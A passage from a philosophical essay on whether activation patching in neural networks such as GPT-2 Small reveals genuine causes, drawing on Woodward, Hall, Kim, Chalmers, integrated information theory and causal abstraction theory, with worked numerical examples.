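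To avoid these combinations, *The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) suppresses a group of neurons by gradually moving the input. The unaltered network computes everything else, so it only enters states that some input produces, but the causes of the suppressed neurons change too. In a small hand-built network that sorts points by quadrant, the method finds links in both directions between the neuron for a quadrant and two first-layer neurons that detect the signs of the point's coordinates. Overwriting the later neuron could never change the earlier ones, so these links are not all causal in Woodward's sense.

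### Does the definition go in a circle?

The conditions for counting as an intervention already use the word "cause". If we need to know what causes what before we can recognise an intervention, it's hard to see how interventions could explain what causation is.

Woodward accepts that his theory doesn't reduce causation to anything non-causal. But he argues that we can test whether X causes Y without already knowing the answer, because the conditions for an intervention require knowing *other* causal facts. To test whether h1 affects y, an experimenter has to know that overwriting h1 doesn't change h2. The line h2 = a − b establishes this without specifying how y depends on h1.

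I think this reply answers the charge that the theory is empty. The theory also has consequences that its rivals reject. On Woodward's account, a gardener's failure to water a plant can cause its death, but not on accounts that require energy or momentum to pass from cause to effect. Nor is interventionism alone in lacking a reduction. *Metaphysics of Causation* surveys theories based on regularities, probabilities, powers, counterfactuals, interventions and processes, and concludes that none of them gives a complete one. The reply's drawback is that a patch won't persuade someone who doubts that anything causes anything, because to accept it as an intervention they would first have to accept that running the code changed the stored number.

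A purely formal definition would avoid the circularity. Geiger, Harding and Icard define interventions as changes to a model's functions, without mentioning causes. But we can make such changes to any set of equations. The encyclopedia's entry imagines one variable that is 0 for a kitten and 1 for a lizard, and another for whether the animal is warm-blooded. Setting the first variable changes the second, although nobody has any idea what turning a lizard into a kitten would involve.

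One response is to count only interventions that are possible in some sense. Woodward suggests that we need a coherent description of the intervention and a well-grounded way to work out what would follow. Overwriting an activation passes this test, since researchers routinely do it. So an experimenter can use the formal definition for the mathematics and point to an actual procedure to explain why the result is causal.

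### Can we alter the parts separately?

Interventionists usually assume modularity, which means that we can change one part of a system while the rest goes on working as before. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the theory of structural causal models, treats each equation in a model as a separate mechanism that we can disrupt without disturbing the others.

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright objects that many systems aren't modular. In a carburettor, several causal relations depend on the shape of the same chamber, so an engineer who reshapes it to alter one relation will also alter others. Cartwright thinks these relations are still causal. If she's right, causal relations don't have to be separately alterable.

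Cartwright's point about modularity matters less for activation patching than for carburettors, because a computation graph is modular by design. A program can overwrite h1 without changing the functions for h2 and y. An experimenter can therefore accept Cartwright's general point and still rely on modularity when patching activations.

But the guarantee covers only activations. GPT-2 Small uses the same weights at every position in a text, so editing an attention head's weights changes what the head does everywhere, much as reshaping the chamber does. The guarantee also doesn't cover the concepts that researchers read into activations. Millière and Buckner point out that single neurons often carry information about several properties. If one neuron responds both to plural nouns and to French, overwriting it to change the first will probably disturb the second. Researchers then have to find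 another pattern of activations they can change without this side effect, and there may not be one.

### Counterfactuals, agents and physics

Another objection is that something about the world has to make a counterfactual true, and perhaps we should explain causation in terms of that instead. In the mathematical network, it is easy to say what makes the counterfactual true, because the network's functions determine what y would have been for any value of h1.

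Woodward agrees that there is normally a scientific explanation of why a counterfactual is true. For a network, that explanation involves the transistors in the machine that runs it and the laws they obey. He doubts that we must also be able to state the explanation without using any counterfactuals. That would require describing laws and mechanisms without counterfactuals. Lewis thought we could, but the issue is unsettled, and no patching experiment depends on it.

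Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed that A causes B if and only if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. They argue that this isn't circular, since we all know from experience what it is to achieve one thing by doing another. Their theory would make causation in a network depend partly on what agents could do with the network.

Menzies and Price's theory has trouble with causes that nobody can manipulate, such as the friction between continental plates that causes an earthquake. They appeal to the resemblance between real plates and the simulations that seismologists can control. But a simulation is a good guide only if the same *causal* processes are at work in both, so this answer seems to rely on the notion of causation they wanted to explain. A free action also isn't necessarily informative, because someone can freely choose to set a barometer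 according to the air pressure.

Woodward's conditions don't mention people, so a memory fault that jammed h1 at 2 could count as an intervention even if nobody knew about it. Millière and Buckner note that outsiders usually can't apply these methods to proprietary models because they lack access to the weights. This limits what outsiders can find out, but it doesn't change what would happen if somebody inside the company patched a given activation.

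Bertrand Russell argued, more radically, in *On the Notion of Cause* (1912) that advanced physics has no place for causes, because its laws are equations relating a system's states at different times. In classical mechanics, for example, an isolated system's earlier state determines its later state and vice versa, so the equations provide no basis for calling one the cause and the other the effect.

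The equation y = h1 + h2 has no direction, since y and h2 together fix h1, but the program step that computes y does. Overwriting h1 before the addition changes y, while overwriting y afterwards leaves h1 as it was. This difference remains even if, as Russell could reply, the chip obeys physical laws that lack this direction.

Pearl accepts something close to Russell's conclusion for the universe as a whole. If a model includes everything, nothing outside it can intervene, and "the manipulator and the manipulated lose their distinction". A network is a small part of the world, so an experimenter can intervene on it from outside. Philosophers still disagree about how much of fundamental physics is causal. An experimenter who patches h1 doesn't need to settle that question unless "genuine" causes must exist at the most fundamental level, and Woodward's theory doesn't claim that they must.

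### Dependence and production

In *Two Concepts of Causation*, Ned Hall argues that "cause" stands for two relations between events: production, and a form of difference-making he calls dependence. An event e depends on c if e would not have occurred without c. Hall holds that production is transitive, so if c produces d and d produces e, then c produces e. Production also connects cause and effect through a continuous series of intermediate events in space and time. The process itself and the laws of nature determine whether it is productive, regardless of its surroundings. Omissions can't produce anything, though events can depend on them.

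Dependence is not transitive, as the small network shows. On the input (1, 1), changing b to 0 would lower h1, and lowering h1 alone would lower y. But changing b to 0 would leave y at 2, because a rise in h2 would offset the fall in h1. So h1 depends on b and y depends on h1, but y doesn't depend on b. On Hall's view, if b produces h1 and h1 produces y, then b produces y. Changing b would never reveal this, because interventions reveal dependence rather than production.

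Hall's main argument for two concepts relies on double prevention, in which one event stops something that would have stopped the effect. We can build a case into a network:

d = max(0, 1 − c)

e = max(0, 1 − d)

When c is 1, d is 0 and e is 1. Patching c to 0 raises d to 1 and lowers e to 0, so e depends on c. But c only keeps d at 0, and the value of e then comes entirely from the constant 1 in its own formula, so it would be odd to say that c generated it. The S-Inhibition Heads seem to work in a similar way, since they help the model choose "Mary" by reducing other heads' attention to "John".

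So a patch measures dependence. Adding an unbroken path in the wiring to that measured effect isn't enough to establish production, because c and e are also connected by an unbroken path, through d. To decide whether anything is produced along that path, we would need an account of what passes from one activation to the next, and the patch doesn't supply one.

Some philosophers think that production is the only real causal relation. If they are right, experimenters who say that c caused e have used the wrong word, but have still correctly predicted what happens when c changes. Cartwright similarly complains that interventionism lets one test of causation override all the others, such as contact between cause and effect or the transfer of energy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concedes that interventionism relies on a single test, but replies that she gives no uncontroversial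 case in which another test does better. Hall counts both production and dependence as causation, which seems more sensible here. An experimenter can then say that the answer depends on the S-Inhibition Heads, and would need further evidence to say that those heads produce it.

### What is left to discover

Finding that one component of a network affects another is rarely a discovery, as it can be in biology when one gene is found to affect another. GPT-2 Small's attention heads form 9,504 pairs in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other, and the architecture provides a route from the earlier head to the later one in every pair. Some change to the earlier head's output will almost certainly affect the later one, which is enough for causation on Woodward's definition. Bleher makes the same point about interventions on single neurons, which show an effect on everything downstream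 and so only reproduce the network's architecture.

An experimenter who reports only that a head is a cause of the output tells readers almost nothing. Reporting how large the effect is, for which change and on which inputs, is far more informative. Wang and colleagues' circuit contained 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, and nobody could have identified those 26 from the architecture.

The weights fix the size of every effect in advance, but Millière and Buckner argue that a full mathematical description of the network would be useless on its own for explaining what the network does in a specific context. Such a description would list a vast number of operations without identifying the parts that matter for the behaviour or showing how they work together. They call it a fallacy to try to settle questions about a system's causal organisation by redescribing it as matrix multiplication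 or next-word prediction.

Researchers also have to find the right grain, which means deciding which activations to group together and which differences between them to ignore. In an example Millière and Buckner describe, a team trained a network to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. The team could read the state of the board from the activations, and when they altered the activations to fit a different board, the predicted moves changed to match. When they described each square as black, white or empty, the network seemed to store the board in a complicated, nonlinear form.

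A second team then described each square as the current player's, the opponent's, or empty. Described this way, the code was much simpler. Each of the three states corresponded to a direction, a fixed pattern of numbers that the network could add to its activations in larger or smaller amounts. When the researchers added the "current player" pattern at an empty square, the network's predictions changed as though that player had a piece there. The computation graph was the same throughout, and both teams could have drawn it before they began. The second team discovered that "mine or yours" is a better description than "black or white" of the differences the network uses.

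Which grain is best depends partly on what the researcher wants to explain. Someone who only needs to know whether a move is legal may be content with a coarser description than someone who wants to predict the probability of every move. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, an explanation is a simpler model that stands in for the network, and researchers must choose which questions it should answer, what form it may take and how to count its errors. Once they have made those choices, how well an explanation does is a fact about the network and doesn't depend on which explanation they prefer.

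## Are activations causes, or is the work done by the mathematics or the hardware?

"The network" can mean a set of equations with fixed weights, or a machine that carries those equations out. It is hard to see how an activation could be a cause in either, because no events occur in a set of equations, and the events in a machine happen to voltages. An activation may be only our name for some of those voltages.

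### One function, different insides

The kind of necessity found in arithmetic isn't enough to make something a cause. Arithmetic seems to pass Malebranche's test for a true cause, because the mind perceives a necessary connection between two numbers and their sum, but it sounds wrong to say that the numbers bring the sum about. The necessity also runs both ways, as in Russell's equations, yet nobody thinks an output causes the activations that went into it.

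A mathematical function is only a pairing of inputs with outputs, so it doesn't specify the steps between them either. The small network from earlier (h1 = a + b, h2 = a − b, y = h1 + h2) pairs every input with 2a. A program that doubles a and never reads b computes the same function but has no h1, so the function can't determine whether h1 causes y.

Two programs can compute the same intermediate value even though it affects the output of only one of them. Geiger and colleagues describe two circuits that each take four binary inputs and output 1 if both pairs of inputs match or neither does.

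| | One circuit | The other circuit |
|---|---|---|
| First inner value | 1 if the first pair matches | 1 if the first pair matches |
| Second inner value | 1 if the second pair matches | The final answer, computed from all four inputs at once |
| Output | 1 if the two inner values agree | A copy of the second inner value |
| Result of flipping the first inner value | The output flips | Nothing changes |

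The first inner value and the output are the same in both circuits on all 16 inputs, so a recording of those two values couldn't show that one circuit uses the first inner value and the other ignores it. Geiger and colleagues therefore don't count a function on its own as a computational model. They hold that anyone who explains behaviour by a computation is committed, at least implicitly, to some causal interpretation of it.

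### What would it be for h1 to have been 2?

A sceptic can reply that the extra lines are mathematics too. On the input (1, 0), h1 is the sum 1 + 0. Asking what y would be if h1 were 2 then looks like asking what y would be if 1 + 0 were 2, and 1 + 0 cannot be 2. Lewis counts any counterfactual with an impossible "if" clause as true. It would then be true that y would have been 3, and also true that y would have been 17.

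Some philosophers think we can reason more usefully than that about impossible suppositions. Sam Baron, Mark Colyvan and David Ripley defend this view in *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference* (2017). One of their examples is the North American cicadas that come out of the ground every 13 years. A proposed explanation is that 13 is prime, so predators with shorter cycles seldom appear in the same year as the cicadas.

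Baron, Colyvan and Ripley ask what would have happened if 13 had had the factors 2 and 6. They alter multiplication to allow this, keep as much of the rest of arithmetic as they can without contradiction, and trace the consequences for cicadas with a 13-year life cycle. The cicadas would then coincide more often with predators that appear every two or six years, and would lose their advantage. This is an account of how mathematics can explain a fact about the world without causing it.

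Patching doesn't require us to suppose that arithmetic is different, since 1 + 0 still equals 1. In a program, h1 names a location that holds a number. The program ordinarily stores the sum a + b there, and the experimenter adds a line that stores 2 instead. The altered program contains no contradiction, and we can find out what it does by running it. In the cicada example, someone has to decide how much of arithmetic to keep, and no experiment could show that they had decided badly.

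The formal definition of an intervention avoids the impossibility in the same way. The intervention replaces h1 = a + b with h1 = 2, and by ordinary arithmetic the new equations give 3 for the input (1, 0).

But arithmetic doesn't explain why the new equations reveal anything about the old ones. We could also have described the network by the equations h1 = a + b and y = 2a. These give the same h1 and y on every ordinary run, but if we replace the first equation with h1 = 2, y doesn't change. We need something other than mathematics to choose between the two descriptions.

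### A specification and a machine that runs it

In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2012) distinguishes a program, which is an abstract object, from its implementation, a physical system in which "circuits and voltages push each other around". On his definition, a system implements a computation if we can map its physical states onto the computation's formal states so that, whenever the rules lead from formal state A to formal state B, a physical state that maps to A reliably causes one that maps to B.

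This has to hold for states that never come up as well as for those that do. It isn't enough that state B followed state A on the occasions when A occurred. The system must be such that it *would* go into B if it were in A. A machine that runs the small network's three lines would therefore store 3 for y if it held 2 for h1 and 1 for h2, although no input produces that pair. A machine that runs y = 2a wouldn't. (Chalmers allows a mapping to leave out states that the system can't reach from certain starting points. Someone who took that option could no longer use this pair to tell the machines apart.)

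Chalmers's definition contains the word "cause", so it won't convince anyone who doubts that there are causes in computers. But it does place any such causes in the machine's physical states. If voltages cause other voltages in any sense, then an activation stored as a pattern of voltages takes part in causal relations in that same sense.

However, the running machine may not store h1, even when the programmer's code contains it. A compiler, which turns the code into instructions for a chip, can simplify (a + b) + (a − b) to 2a when a and b are whole numbers, which removes h1.

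### When the chip never stores what researchers patch

The weights that attention heads assign to positions in a text are a similar case. At each position, a head's weights add up to 1, and the head mixes information from the positions it draws on in proportion to those weights.

The standard way to compute this is to fill in a table of scores, one for each pair of positions, and turn it into a table of weights. To get the weights for a position, the program takes the exponential of each of its scores and divides each result by their sum. For a text of 1,024 tokens, the maximum for GPT-2, each table has more than a million entries. Writing the tables to the chip's main memory and reading them back can take longer than the arithmetic.

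*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that avoids this. It works through the text in blocks that fit into a small, fast memory on the chip, and updates a running result after each block. Suppose a head draws on just two positions, where the exponentials of the scores are 1 and 3 and the numbers to mix are 4 and 8.

- The standard method adds the exponentials to get 4, divides to get weights of 1/4 and 3/4, and computes 1/4 × 4 + 3/4 × 8 = 7.
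- FlashAttention, with one position per block, has a total of 1 and a result of 4 after the first block. After the second block it has a total of 4 and a result of (1 × 4 + 3 × 8) / 4 = 7.

(FlashAttention also rescales the exponentials to keep them from growing too large, which doesn't affect the result.) The second calculation never produces 1/4 or 3/4. Dao and colleagues prove that the two methods give the same output, and the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) also classes FlashAttention as exact. In one of Dao and colleagues' tests on a version of GPT-2, FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic than the standard method but moved only 4.4 gigabytes to and from main memory, compared with 40.3. It took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7.

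To find out what would happen if a head attended elsewhere, a researcher may overwrite its attention weights. Setting both to 1/2, for example, changes the output from 7 to 6. This requires running a version of the program that computes the weights. On that version, it is reasonable to say that the weight of 3/4 helped cause the output of 7, but a chip running FlashAttention has no state that this claim could describe.

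One could argue that the weight exists there too, as the ratio of an exponential to the total. The chip no longer has the first position's exponential when it gets the final total, so this ratio relates quantities that exist at different times. It could still be a cause, just as a year's average rainfall can affect a harvest though no single moment contains the average. But nobody can overwrite the ratio directly. To get the output of 6, the experimenter has to change the exponentials, and setting them to 2 and 2 works as well as 5 and 5.

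I think it is better to treat claims about attention weights as claims about the specification, and so about any machine that follows its steps one by one. Other claims carry over unchanged to the faster program, FlashAttention, which briefly holds the scores on the chip and writes each head's output to memory. Wang and colleagues patched the outputs of the S-Inhibition Heads, so their result depends little on which program is used.

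### Does the processor play the part of God?

Even if the machine does store h1, no wire connects the place that holds h1 to the place that will hold y. The processor fetches h1 and h2, adds them and writes the sum as y. Without the processor, the stored h1 would have no effect on y.

This resembles occasionalism closely enough to test the comparison, though philosophers of computation don't usually make it. Malebranche held that natural causes are only occasions on which God acts. Similarly, the fact that h1 is 2 might be only the occasion on which the processor, following the program's rules, writes a 3.

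Chalmers comes close to this comparison in a thought experiment. He imagines replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with demons that play the same causal role, then merging the demons until a single one maintains the whole pattern, perhaps as marks on paper. He calls the remaining demon "a kind of causal facilitator" and holds that the marks still causally affect each other. An occasionalist would say that only the demon causes anything.

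The two cases differ in how the agent comes to act. Malebranche's God doesn't learn of the fire from the fire itself, because created things can't act on Him, but a processor has to read h1. In the main memory of most computers, a bit is the presence or absence of a small charge on a capacitor. To read it, the circuit connects the capacitor to a wire at an intermediate voltage. A charged capacitor raises the wire's voltage slightly and an empty one lowers it. An amplifier turns this difference into a full signal, which switches transistors elsewhere in the chip. Reading disturbs the charge, so the circuit then restores it.

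The stored value acts on the processor before the processor writes anything. If the capacitor holding that value loses its charge, y can come out wrong even though the processor is working perfectly. The comparison with occasionalism therefore fails, because the activation and the processor are causes together. Similarly, a pump in a player piano supplies all the force that strikes the strings, but the paper roll still influences the tune because its holes determine which strings the hammers hit.

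Someone who wants causes to produce their effects, rather than just make a difference to them, may still be dissatisfied. A transistor works like a tap. The voltage at one terminal determines whether current can flow between two others, but the power supply provides the current. Hardly any of the energy in the state that stores y comes from the state that stored h1. If opening a tap only removes an obstacle, then on Hall's account y depends on h1, but h1 doesn't produce y.

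But nerve cells work in much the same way. One cell releases a chemical that opens channels in the membrane of the next, and existing differences in concentration and voltage drive charged particles through the channels. By this standard, brain cells hardly ever produce activity in one another. The standard may be right, but it gives us no reason to single out computers.

### Causal structure in integrated information theory

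A nerve fibre is a lasting link between two particular cells, whereas the circuit that adds h1 to h2 then performs countless other additions. Supporters of integrated information theory (IIT), the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's theory of consciousness, think such differences are decisive. IIT identifies a system's experience with its causal structure, which *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes as "what the physical system can do to itself". A number called Φ measures how far that structure goes beyond the structures of the system's separate parts.

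Like Geiger and colleagues, supporters of integrated information theory (IIT) deny that a system's function determines its causal structure. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a published example of three systems with the same function and overall dynamics but different causal structures and values of Φ, IIT's measure of integrated information.

In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Christof Koch apply the theory to a computer that simulates a brain. They say we should analyse the machine's physical parts, such as its transistors. They suspect it would break up into many tiny systems with low Φ, because each part of a digital circuit connects directly with only a few others. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), this holds whatever software the computer runs. But under the theory, a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would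 be conscious.

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, supported this suspicion with a demonstration for simple cases. They analysed pairs of systems built from units that are either on or off, in which one system was a basic stored-program computer that simulated the other with full functional equivalence. They concluded that, under integrated information theory (IIT), two such systems can differ in what they experience, whatever the function of the simulated system. This conclusion depends on IIT, which many scientists reject, and the computer they analysed is far simpler than a modern graphics chip.

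If Findlay and colleagues are right, a computer that runs GPT-2 Small doesn't have the causal structure shown in the network's computation graph. This doesn't rule out talk of causes inside the network. Supporters of integrated information theory (IIT) also work out causal structure by asking what would happen if units were in other states. They deny that the stored numbers together form a single causal whole, but their theory doesn't imply that overwriting one of those numbers would leave the output unchanged.

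A low Φ is not evidence that activations cause nothing. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) explains that, under the theory, a feed-forward system, in which signals only travel onwards, has a Φ of zero even if it performs the same function as a system with high Φ. A forward pass is feed-forward. If engineers built GPT-2 Small with a separate physical unit for every activation and a wire for every connection, its units would clearly affect one another, yet its Φ for a forward pass would be zero.

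Chalmers argues that a computer can really have the causal structure it simulates. He uses the term "causal topology" for the pattern of interaction among a system's parts, regardless of what the parts are made of or how the links work. Swapping a mechanical link in a telephone exchange for an electrical one preserves the topology if the same things still depend on each other. Likewise, a computer has the same topology as the system it simulates if its states depend on each other in the same pattern as that system's parts. A simulated hurricane still isn't a hurricane, because hurricanes also need wind.

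Chalmers's view fits neural networks even better than it fits brains. We can ask whether a simulated brain shares the causal structure of the original, which has its own physical connections, but GPT-2 Small isn't a copy of an original. It is a specification and the machines that run it, and a machine can run it properly without copying anything else. In *The causal topography of cognition*, Stevan Harnad (2012) replies to Chalmers that computers can simulate the causal structure of cognition but can't implement it. Even if he's right about cognition, his objection doesn't apply to neural networks, because their steps are already computations.

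Chalmers has also argued, in *The Virtual and the Real* (2018), that virtual objects are real digital objects. *The Virtual as the Digital* (2020), his reply to critics, develops this view with particular attention to data structures. One of those critics, Claus Beisbart, objects in *Virtual Realism* (2019) that if the argument works for a cat in virtual reality, it should also work for the objects in scientific simulations. Perhaps a digital galaxy isn't enough like a galaxy to count as one, but an activation only has to be a digital object. An experimenter can therefore accept Beisbart's objection and still use activation patching.

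### Do the voltages leave the activation anything to do?

Even if a physical state stores h1, it may cause y only because of its voltages, with the fact that it stores a 2 playing no part. Jaegwon Kim pressed this kind of worry against philosophers who think that mental states depend on brain states without being identical to them. Applied to an activation, his exclusion argument runs as follows:

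1. The physical state of the chip is enough by itself to bring about the later state that stores y.
2. h1's being 2 depends on the chip's physical state but isn't the same thing, since another chip could store the same 2 differently.
3. The later state isn't overdetermined, which means that it doesn't have two separate causes that are each enough for it, like the death of a man whom two assassins shoot at the same moment.
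4. So h1's being 2 doesn't cause the later state.

Kim had a way to avoid this conclusion for computers. He thought that if we can define a property by its causes and effects, then each instance of the property is the physical state that plays that role on that occasion, with all of that state's causal powers. He worried about conscious experience because he doubted that we could define it this way, but an activation is much easier to define. In the small network, h1 is whatever state results from adding a and b and gives y when the machine adds h2 to it. Premise 2 is then false of this particular h1 in this particular chip.

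This answer may seem to imply that the number 2 causes nothing, since the cause in each chip is whatever state that chip uses. But the exclusion argument also threatens the causal role of the voltages, which depend on electrons, and electrons might depend on something deeper. Ned Block asked whether anything would have causal powers if there were no bottom level. If nothing would, the argument is probably flawed.

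Woodward thinks it is a mistake to treat causing like pushing, where one thing can do all the pushing and leave none for anything else. An intervention on h1 would change y, and so would an intervention on the voltages, and neither fact rules out the other. Kim accepted that his exclusion argument concerned production, and he held that people act only if their thoughts produce their movements, so mere dependence isn't enough. Whether or not that's true of people, experimenters can report that an output depends on an activation without claiming that the activation does anything comparable to acting.

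Michael Baumgartner argued against Woodward using Woodward's own definition, which says an intervention on h1 may affect y only by a route that goes through h1. Nobody can change h1 without changing the voltages that store it, and those voltages affect y. Because h1 consists in the voltages, they aren't its effects, so their route to y doesn't go through h1. Nothing anyone could do would therefore count as an intervention on h1, and Woodward's definition would imply that h1 causes nothing.

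Woodward responded by amending the definition of an intervention so that intervening on a variable may also change whatever the variable consists in. We normally hold other causes fixed so that we don't mistake their effects for those of the variable we are testing. A drug trial can do this by giving some patients a placebo. But h1 can't change without a change in at least one of the voltages that store it, so Woodward thinks it makes no sense to demand that they all be held fixed.

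Baumgartner objects that experiments can no longer distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanies it. If only the voltages mattered and h1 just came along with them, every patch would give the same result as if h1 were a cause. He is right about the experiments, but the patch has already shown that y depends on the value of h1, so h1 isn't idle in that sense. It could still be idle in the sense that it doesn't physically produce y, but interventionists never claimed that it did.

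The amendment needs a safeguard when a variable can take the same value in several ways. Total cholesterol, which doctors once treated as a cause of heart disease, is an example. It includes different kinds of cholesterol with different effects, so we can't say what raising it would do without saying which kind goes up. We can create the same problem in the small network by calling h1 "high" when it is at least 1. If h2 is 1 and the experimenter makes h1 high, y may be 2 or 3. A single activation in a digital machine rarely has this problem, because every way of storing a 2 leads to the same y. But a variable in an algorithm may correspond to thousands of activations, and then we can't assume that every way of giving it the same value has the same effect.

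### Which description makes the difference?

In *Nonreductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009), Christian List and Peter Menzies turn Kim's argument around. They require a cause to be proportional to its effect, meaning that the effect occurs if the cause does and doesn't occur if the cause doesn't. In Stephen Yablo's example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. If the triangle hadn't been scarlet, it would probably have been another shade of red, and the pigeon would still have pecked. So by this test, the cause is that the triangle was red.

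Digital hardware is close to an ideal case for List and Menzies's account. Suppose that a circuit treats anything above 0.6 volts as a 1, and that the voltage on some wire is 1.02. If it hadn't been exactly 1.02, it would probably have been 1.01 or 1.03, and y would have been the same, because engineers design circuits to tolerate small variations in voltage. The exact voltage therefore fails their test, but the stored bit can pass it, because flipping the bit could change y. On their account, the higher-level description excludes the lower-level one here.

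It seems too strong to say that the exact voltage isn't a cause at all. It affects how much heat the chip gives off, and an engineer tracing an intermittent fault may need to know it. It seems better to treat proportionality as Woodward does, as a reason to prefer one causal claim to another, because a proportional claim tells us more about which changes would matter.

Proportionality can also help researchers choose a description of a network, depending on which effect they want to explain. In Wang and colleagues' patches of the S-Inhibition Heads, the position of the repeated name was enough to determine which of the two names the network favoured on average. To explain that average preference, "the heads carried the original position" is a proportional cause, and adding the name's identity makes the description too specific. Position alone is too coarse to explain the exact logit difference,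 because the name's identity also affected it.

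## What must be true for an algorithm to be a causal abstraction of a network?

An algorithm that explains a whole network leaves out far more detail than the claim "the heads carried the original position", because it replaces thousands of activations with a handful of variables. Causal abstraction theory includes a series of definitions for when such a summary is accurate.

### One equation

The most general definition is exact transformation, which Paul Rubenstein and colleagues proposed in 2017 and Geiger and colleagues later extended. It relates two structural causal models: a detailed one, L, which here is the network, and a simpler one, H, which here is the algorithm. If i is an intervention on the network, then L_i is the altered network and Run(L_i) lists the values that all its variables take when it runs. The alignment map τ turns a state of the network into a state of the algorithm,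 and ω turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. H is an exact transformation of L if, for every permitted intervention i,

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

In words, we can alter the network, run it and translate the result, or we can translate the alteration and run the algorithm, and both routes lead to the same state. Some network states and interventions may have no translation, but every state and permitted intervention of the algorithm must be the translation of something. (ω must also respect inclusion. If one intervention fixes everything another does and more besides, its translation must fix at least as much as the other's.)

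The definition assumes a detailed model, L, with variables, a function for each, and a list of permitted interventions. The equation doesn't test whether those functions describe real causes, and it could hold just as well between two sets of equations about any subject. The algorithm's variables inherit their causal status from the activations through τ, so under any alignment they are causes only if overwriting an activation really does change what the machine does next.

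Whether an algorithm is an exact transformation of a network also depends on the list of permitted interventions. If the list contains only choices of input, τ can read the input from the network's state, calculate all the algorithm's variables from it, and ignore everything else the network does. The equation then holds even for a network that gives wrong answers. Exact transformation therefore puts no useful constraint on a network's interior unless the list includes interventions there, and even then τ may do enough of the computation itself to make the result suspect.

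### Grouping activations into variables

Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern introduced a stricter notion, constructive abstraction, in 2019. Each variable X of the algorithm gets its own group of network variables, Π_X. The groups can't overlap, and some network variables may belong to none of them. A separate map π_X turns the values in X's group into a value of X. The alignment map is then just these separate maps put together:

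τ(v) = the values π_X(v restricted to Π_X), one for each X

The permitted interventions set whole groups of activations, and the same maps translate these interventions into interventions on the algorithm. H is a constructive abstraction of L if the equation for exact transformation holds with this τ and ω. The alignment map can no longer compute one variable of the algorithm from activations that belong to another. But the definition assumes that the network uses different activations for different jobs, and it implies nothing about the effects of patching activations outside every group.

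Geiger, Harding and Icard give a network small enough to check. It does the earlier task of comparing two pairs of shapes, except that each input is now 0 or 1. ReLU(n) is n if n is positive and 0 otherwise. With p for the first hidden layer and q for the second, the network is:

p1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), p2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), p3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), p4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

q1 = ReLU(p1 + p2 − p3 − p4), q2 = ReLU(p3 + p4 − p1 − p2), q3 = ReLU(p1 + p2), q4 = ReLU(p3 + p4)

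y = ReLU(q1 + q2 − 0.99 × q3 − 0.99 × q4)

An output of 0 means "same", and any positive output means "different". The algorithm is also the same as before. B1 is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 otherwise, B2 does the same for the second pair, and the answer is "same" if B1 equals B2. The alignment assigns p1 and p2 to B1 and counts equal values as a match. It assigns p3 and p4 to B2 in the same way. The second hidden layer isn't in any group.

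Starting from the input (1, 0, 1, 0), where neither pair matches, we patch p1 and p2 with their values from any input whose first pair matches.

| | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Network's output | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, "same" | B1 = 0, B2 = 0, "same" |
| p1 and p2 patched to (0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0.01, "different" | B1 = 1, B2 = 0, "different" |

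The last two weights have to be negative. On the ordinary run they bring the sum to −1.98, which ReLU turns into 0. If both were +0.99, the output would be 1.98, and the network would wrongly classify two mismatched pairs as "different".

The other cases are quick to check because the second layer uses only the sum of p1 and p2, which is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and the sum of p3 and p4, which works the same way. The 16 ordinary runs, the 256 ways of patching the first pair of activations, the 256 for the second and the 4,096 for both therefore reduce to four combinations of sums. The output is 0 when the two sums are equal and 0.01 when they differ, as the algorithm predicts.

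However, the rule that equal values count as a match also applies to p1 = p2 = 1, a state that no input produces. If an experimenter sets those values while the second pair matches, the network outputs 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, or "different", whereas the algorithm has two matches and outputs "same". Beckers and Halpern required each map to cover every possible value of its group, so this alignment fails by their standard. Geiger and colleagues allow a map to leave values out. In their method for testing an algorithm with interchange interventions, a map covers only the values that some input produces in the group. The network qualifies under that method, but only for those values.

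Geiger and colleagues also prove that any alignment of this kind amounts to dropping some variables (here the second hidden layer), merging others into groups, and then merging values, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become "no match". If the equation holds, we can predict the effects of the permitted interventions without the detail we threw away.

How much we learn from showing that an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network depends on how detailed the algorithm is. Even an ablation experiment fits the definition, with an algorithm whose only variables are the input, the output, and whether the experimenter has removed a component. If that algorithm is right, removing the component has the predicted effect. But as Geiger and colleagues point out, the algorithm has no variable for the concept the component is supposed to carry, so it can't describe how the network uses that concept.

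### When one value can come about in several ways

In the same/different network, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are two ways for the first pair to be a mismatch, and it makes no difference which one an experimenter inserts. The definition requires this. If two interventions i and j have the same translation, so that ω(i) = ω(j), then

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)) = Run(H_ω(j)) = τ(Run(L_j))

Every permitted way of setting one of the algorithm's variables to a given value must therefore have the same effects on the algorithm's variables.

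In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines studied what happens when this condition fails. Their main example is the earlier one of total cholesterol, the sum of a harmful kind (LDL) and a protective kind (HDL). As an invented illustration, suppose a patient's risk score is LDL minus HDL. A patient with an LDL of 130 and an HDL of 50 has a total of 180 and a score of 80. A drug that raises the total to 200 by adding LDL raises the score to 100, but one that adds HDL instead lowers the score to 60. Setting total cholesterol to 200 is therefore an ambiguous manipulation.

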